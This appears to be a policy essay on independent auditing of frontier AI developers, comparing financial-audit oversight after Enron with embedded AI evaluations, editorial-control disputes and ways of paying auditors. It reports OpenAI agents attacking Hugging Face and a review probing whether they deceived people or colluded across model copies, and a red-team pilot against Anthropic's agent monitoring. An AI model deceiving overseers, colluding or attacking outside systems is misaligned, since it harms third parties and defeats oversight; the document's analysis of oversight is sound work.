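The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts for years. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work. The large accounting firms reviewed the quality of each other's work at the time, and a month after the bankruptcy, Deloitte announced that Andersen had passed its latest review.

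Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave a committee of independent directors, instead of management, the job of hiring a public company's auditor. The act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and can fine or ban auditors. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers, so the firms it inspects have little financial influence over it.

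However, the company being audited still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Writing in 2013, they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes failures in particular audits without naming the client. The private part criticises the firm's quality controls, such as how it supervises staff or checks for conflicts of interest. By law, those criticisms stay private if the firm deals with them to the PCAOB's satisfaction within twelve months of the report. Otherwise the PCAOB publishes them. In October 2011 it did this to one of the four largest firms for the first time, releasing criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008.

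A rule like this would suit many weaknesses in AI safeguards. It gives the company a deadline and a strong incentive to meet it, and keeps the details from attackers while the company fixes the problem. But investors went more than three years without seeing the criticisms of Deloitte, and even twelve months is a long time for a developer that releases several models a year. If a firm fixes its problems, the public never learns that it had any, so outsiders can't tell a firm with good controls from one that needs correcting after every inspection.

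Inspections also depend on the inspected firm not knowing in advance what will be examined. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired helped them, as did one person who still worked at the PCAOB. The KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived, and KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An AI developer that knew which logs an evaluator would request could tidy them in the same way.

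More than twenty years of inspections haven't made audits reliably good. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. Inspectors mostly choose riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. No comparable figure exists from before 2002, so it is hard to say how much inspections have improved audits.

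*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would write standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that developers can't shop around for the auditor who asks for the least, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. Until such a body exists, it suggests that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good the audits are.

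### Two reviews inside AI companies

In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's agent monitoring, in the first embedded review of a frontier developer's internal systems. The employee found weaknesses, one of which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours of its discovery. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR thought some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. That is good evidence that working inside the company helped.

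The pilot was also small and covered only part of the monitoring. Anthropic and METR had only tentative plans for a follow-up, and METR's public report doesn't describe a formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a weakness. Such a procedure matters most at a company that would refuse, though nothing about the episode suggests that Anthropic would have.

The second review followed the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that people can't fully trust, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They focused mainly on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

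The investigation was originally planned for two days. Reuters reported that it grew to six days over three visits after the reviewers pointed out gaps in the data, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The three reviewers also had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

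METR had said in a post on 28 July that a full investigation should establish whether the agents took active steps to deceive people, whether different copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thought this could take weeks or months, though a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The six-day inquiry at OpenAI was of this narrower kind.

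The contract let OpenAI redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. OpenAI redacted some information, and the reviewers changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to its comments. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The reviewers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

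They also disclosed that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this worry influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Few auditors would admit this, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust, though readers can't tell what the report would have emphasised without that worry. Taking it into account was probably reasonable in this case, since a developer that regretted inviting outsiders might not do so again, and the public would then learn less about the next incident. But if every evaluator always does the same, reports will be consistently milder than developers' conduct deserves.

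This pressure comes from the companies' control over access, not from fees. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needs their permission for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with this privileged access "know that it comes at a cost". Changing how evaluators are paid would therefore solve only part of the problem. The factories in the Gujarat experiment couldn't turn away the auditor they were randomly assigned, and evaluators of AI developers have no such protection.

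### The dispute over editorial control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing access", desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions similar to those of its own risk-assessment teams. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

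OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". It wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and companies could protect sensitive information.

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions that month in an open letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. The evaluators asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions also rule out significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the result.

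The companies took a harder line in private, according to two people cited in an October Reuters report. The two people said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted by 8 October.

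Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all its discussions. It said that when it has worked with an evaluator before, the evaluator controls its own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decides what to publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work and build a relationship with it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

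OpenAI's distinction between approving a report and redacting it depends on how broadly a contract defines "confidential". Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is nonpublic. If an evaluator finds that monitors missed 8% of serious violations, that figure is the main finding, and the company has never disclosed it. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such terms, a company could remove the main finding without claiming a right to approve the report.

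Amodei's list of grounds for redaction is narrower, but "commercially sensitive" and "security-sensitive" could both cover the 8% figure. Someone familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, leading to arguments and redactions. The wording of the grounds therefore matters less than who decides whether a passage fits them. Under Europe's drug policy, a public agency decides, but neither company has publicly proposed giving that decision to anyone other than the parties to the contract.

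Anthropic's rule for new firms is harder to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A firm that doesn't know the company's systems could easily misread a result or reveal a secret by accident, so some review before publication makes sense. But Anthropic could point out mistakes with a right to comment and remove secrets with a right to redact. A right to approve adds only the power to block a report that is accurate and reveals nothing sensitive, and the rule gives Anthropic that power over new firms, which most need its goodwill.

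#### Faculty

In September, Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator and said what evaluators could access and how they would report were still under discussion. It isn't clear whether Faculty counts as a new firm under the approval rule. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

Faculty belongs to Accenture, a consulting company that announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. Faculty's parent company therefore earns money from the success of the models Faculty will examine. This looks very much like the commercial tie that the evaluators' conditions rule out, and resembles the consulting work that Congress, after Enron, stopped auditors from selling to their audit clients, though it doesn't show that Faculty would soften a report. At a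 minimum, Faculty's reports should disclose the partnership and describe what separates its evaluators from Accenture's sales staff.

By early December, there was no sign of a published agreement between Faculty and Anthropic, or of a first report. Anthropic and the other signatories of the White House Accord will have to settle some contract terms by its deadline at the end of the month, but they may not make them public.

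#### Keeping evaluators from working for rivals

The companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion would have employees observe embedded teams as they work. Another would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another.

The second measure would protect secrets but could harm independence. If the ban applied to whole organisations, six developers that each wanted an embedded team would need six qualified organisations, and each organisation would get all its embedded work from one developer. It would lose all that work if it lost the developer's favour. Evaluators would also see inside only one developer, although those who have seen good monitoring at one are more likely to notice poor monitoring at another. A ban on individuals, with strict separation between teams in the same organisation, would protect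 secrets with less harm.

A developer's employee who sits in while an evaluator tests a system can answer questions and prevent accidents, but other staff may not speak frankly to the evaluator in front of a colleague. Private interviews would mostly solve this problem.

### GovAI's terms for embedded assessments

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by researchers at GovAI, proposes contract terms for such reviews. Evaluators would work at a developer continuously and get the same access as employees who do similar work. If the developer refused a request for more information, it would have to give a specific reason.

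At least once a quarter, the evaluators would publish a detailed report with the scope of their work, their findings and evidence, the limits of what they could establish, and any recommendations that the company hadn't yet addressed. The company would see the report first and could point out factual errors. It could redact sensitive information, but only on narrow grounds and not because a finding was unfavourable. The evaluators would control the rest of the report and state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. The company would then publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for declining the others.

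If evaluators conclude that monitoring is weak on the computers that train the next model, and the company removes the figures as security-sensitive, readers may dismiss the criticism because they see no evidence for it. The statement on redactions would tell them that the evaluators based their conclusion on figures the company removed. It would help even more if evaluators said whether the missing material makes the company look better or worse, but the paper doesn't ask for this.

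The proposal also covers what happens when a company doesn't act. Evaluators would first take their findings to a named senior employee who is formally responsible for responding, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved problems would go to the board or a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Eventually, evaluators could also report to a government body in particularly serious cases where the company's own oversight had failed. The proposal leaves this step for later because companies may not volunteer for a review that could end in a report to the state. It doesn't specify how serious a problem must be before evaluators escalate it.

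The paper proposes that developers promise not to sue evaluators for testing within the agreed scope or for reporting through the agreed process. It also proposes preserving any whistleblowing rights evaluators have, which matters most where a contract gives them no way to report to the authorities.

A permanent team of evaluators would address several weaknesses of the first two reviews. Evaluators already inside OpenAI in July could have asked for transcripts straight away, through people they knew and under terms already signed. A permanent team would also remove the company's choice of when to be examined. A company that can choose may invite evaluators only when it expects good results.

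But evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year may come to see them as colleagues. The paper suggests that the findings be reviewed periodically by people from the evaluator's organisation who don't work at the developer. It also suggests rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job at a developer they have assessed or at one of its competitors. Senior bank examiners in the United States face a one-year restriction of this kind. The rules can't be too strict, because a blanket ban on anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many of the few people who can do the work.

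The paper treats the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, at least two per plant, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Those inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, so a plant that dislikes their reports can't replace them. Embedded evaluators would work under a contract with the company they examine. Good contract terms would protect a particular report, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract or choose someone else next time.

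### Ways to appoint and pay auditors

An auditor can depend on a developer for money, for access or for both. The main alternatives deal with these differently.

| Who appoints and pays | What it solves | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Quick to arrange; needs no new law; the developer can choose someone it trusts with its secrets | Auditors have a reason to be lenient, and the developer can drop a critical one |
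| A pooled fund: developers contribute, and an independent body assigns auditors at a set fee | No single developer controls an auditor's income or future work | The industry may press the fund for cheap or friendly audits; there are few auditors to assign |
| A regulator | The developer can't choose or dismiss the auditor; with legal powers, the regulator can compel access | The regulator may lack money or expertise, come under political pressure, or keep the results private |
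| An insurer | The insurer loses money if its inspectors miss a danger | The policy limits the insurer's loss; the insurer has little reason to publish what it finds |

Some evidence suggests that it matters who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. By the same reasoning, a small fee for one AI audit might do little harm by itself, but a large consulting relationship alongside it could do much more.

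*Frontier AI Auditing* calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A pooled fund is closest to what worked in Gujarat. For example, six developers might each contribute $5 million a year, and an independent board would use the $30 million to pay flat fees to evaluators it chose by lot. The lottery works less well if only three organisations qualify, because each evaluator would expect to deal with the same developer again soon, perhaps in a different role. A pooled fund also doesn't give evaluators access unless developers commit in advance to admitting whoever the board sends.

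A developer can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. British financial regulators can order a review of a firm by an outside "skilled person", choose the reviewer themselves and make the firm pay. The regulator then doesn't need a large specialist staff or budget of its own. An AI regulator with the same power could appoint METR or an accounting firm to examine a developer after an incident, even if the developer hadn't invited a review. The regulator would still have to decide how much of the report to publish, and the reviewer, though independent of the developer, might depend on the regulator for work.

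Insurers have combined cover with inspection since the nineteenth century, when companies that insured steam boilers began sending engineers to examine them. Boiler explosions were common enough for insurers to learn which inspections worked, and small enough for them to pay the claims. A catastrophe caused by AI would be too rare for insurers to learn from in this way and too large for them to cover. Suppose a developer has a $1 billion policy, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and an inspection would lower the yearly chance of one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The inspection would save the insurer an expected 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $500,000 a year, and would save society as a whole $50 million. An insurer that looked only at its own losses would pay no more than $500,000 for the inspection. Insurance is therefore better suited to ordinary failures, such as an agent that damages a customer's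 records, than to catastrophic risk.

Back-checks could accompany any of these arrangements, and developers could start them without a new fund or law. A company that already hosts one evaluator could let a second repeat a random fifth of the tests, without telling the first which ones. In Gujarat, the back-checks were done by engineering colleges that had no licence to audit the factories in the experiment, so they couldn't gain clients by discrediting the auditors or lose any by being strict. A university laboratory or a government AI institute would be in a similar position if it didn't rely on the developer for funding or early access to models.
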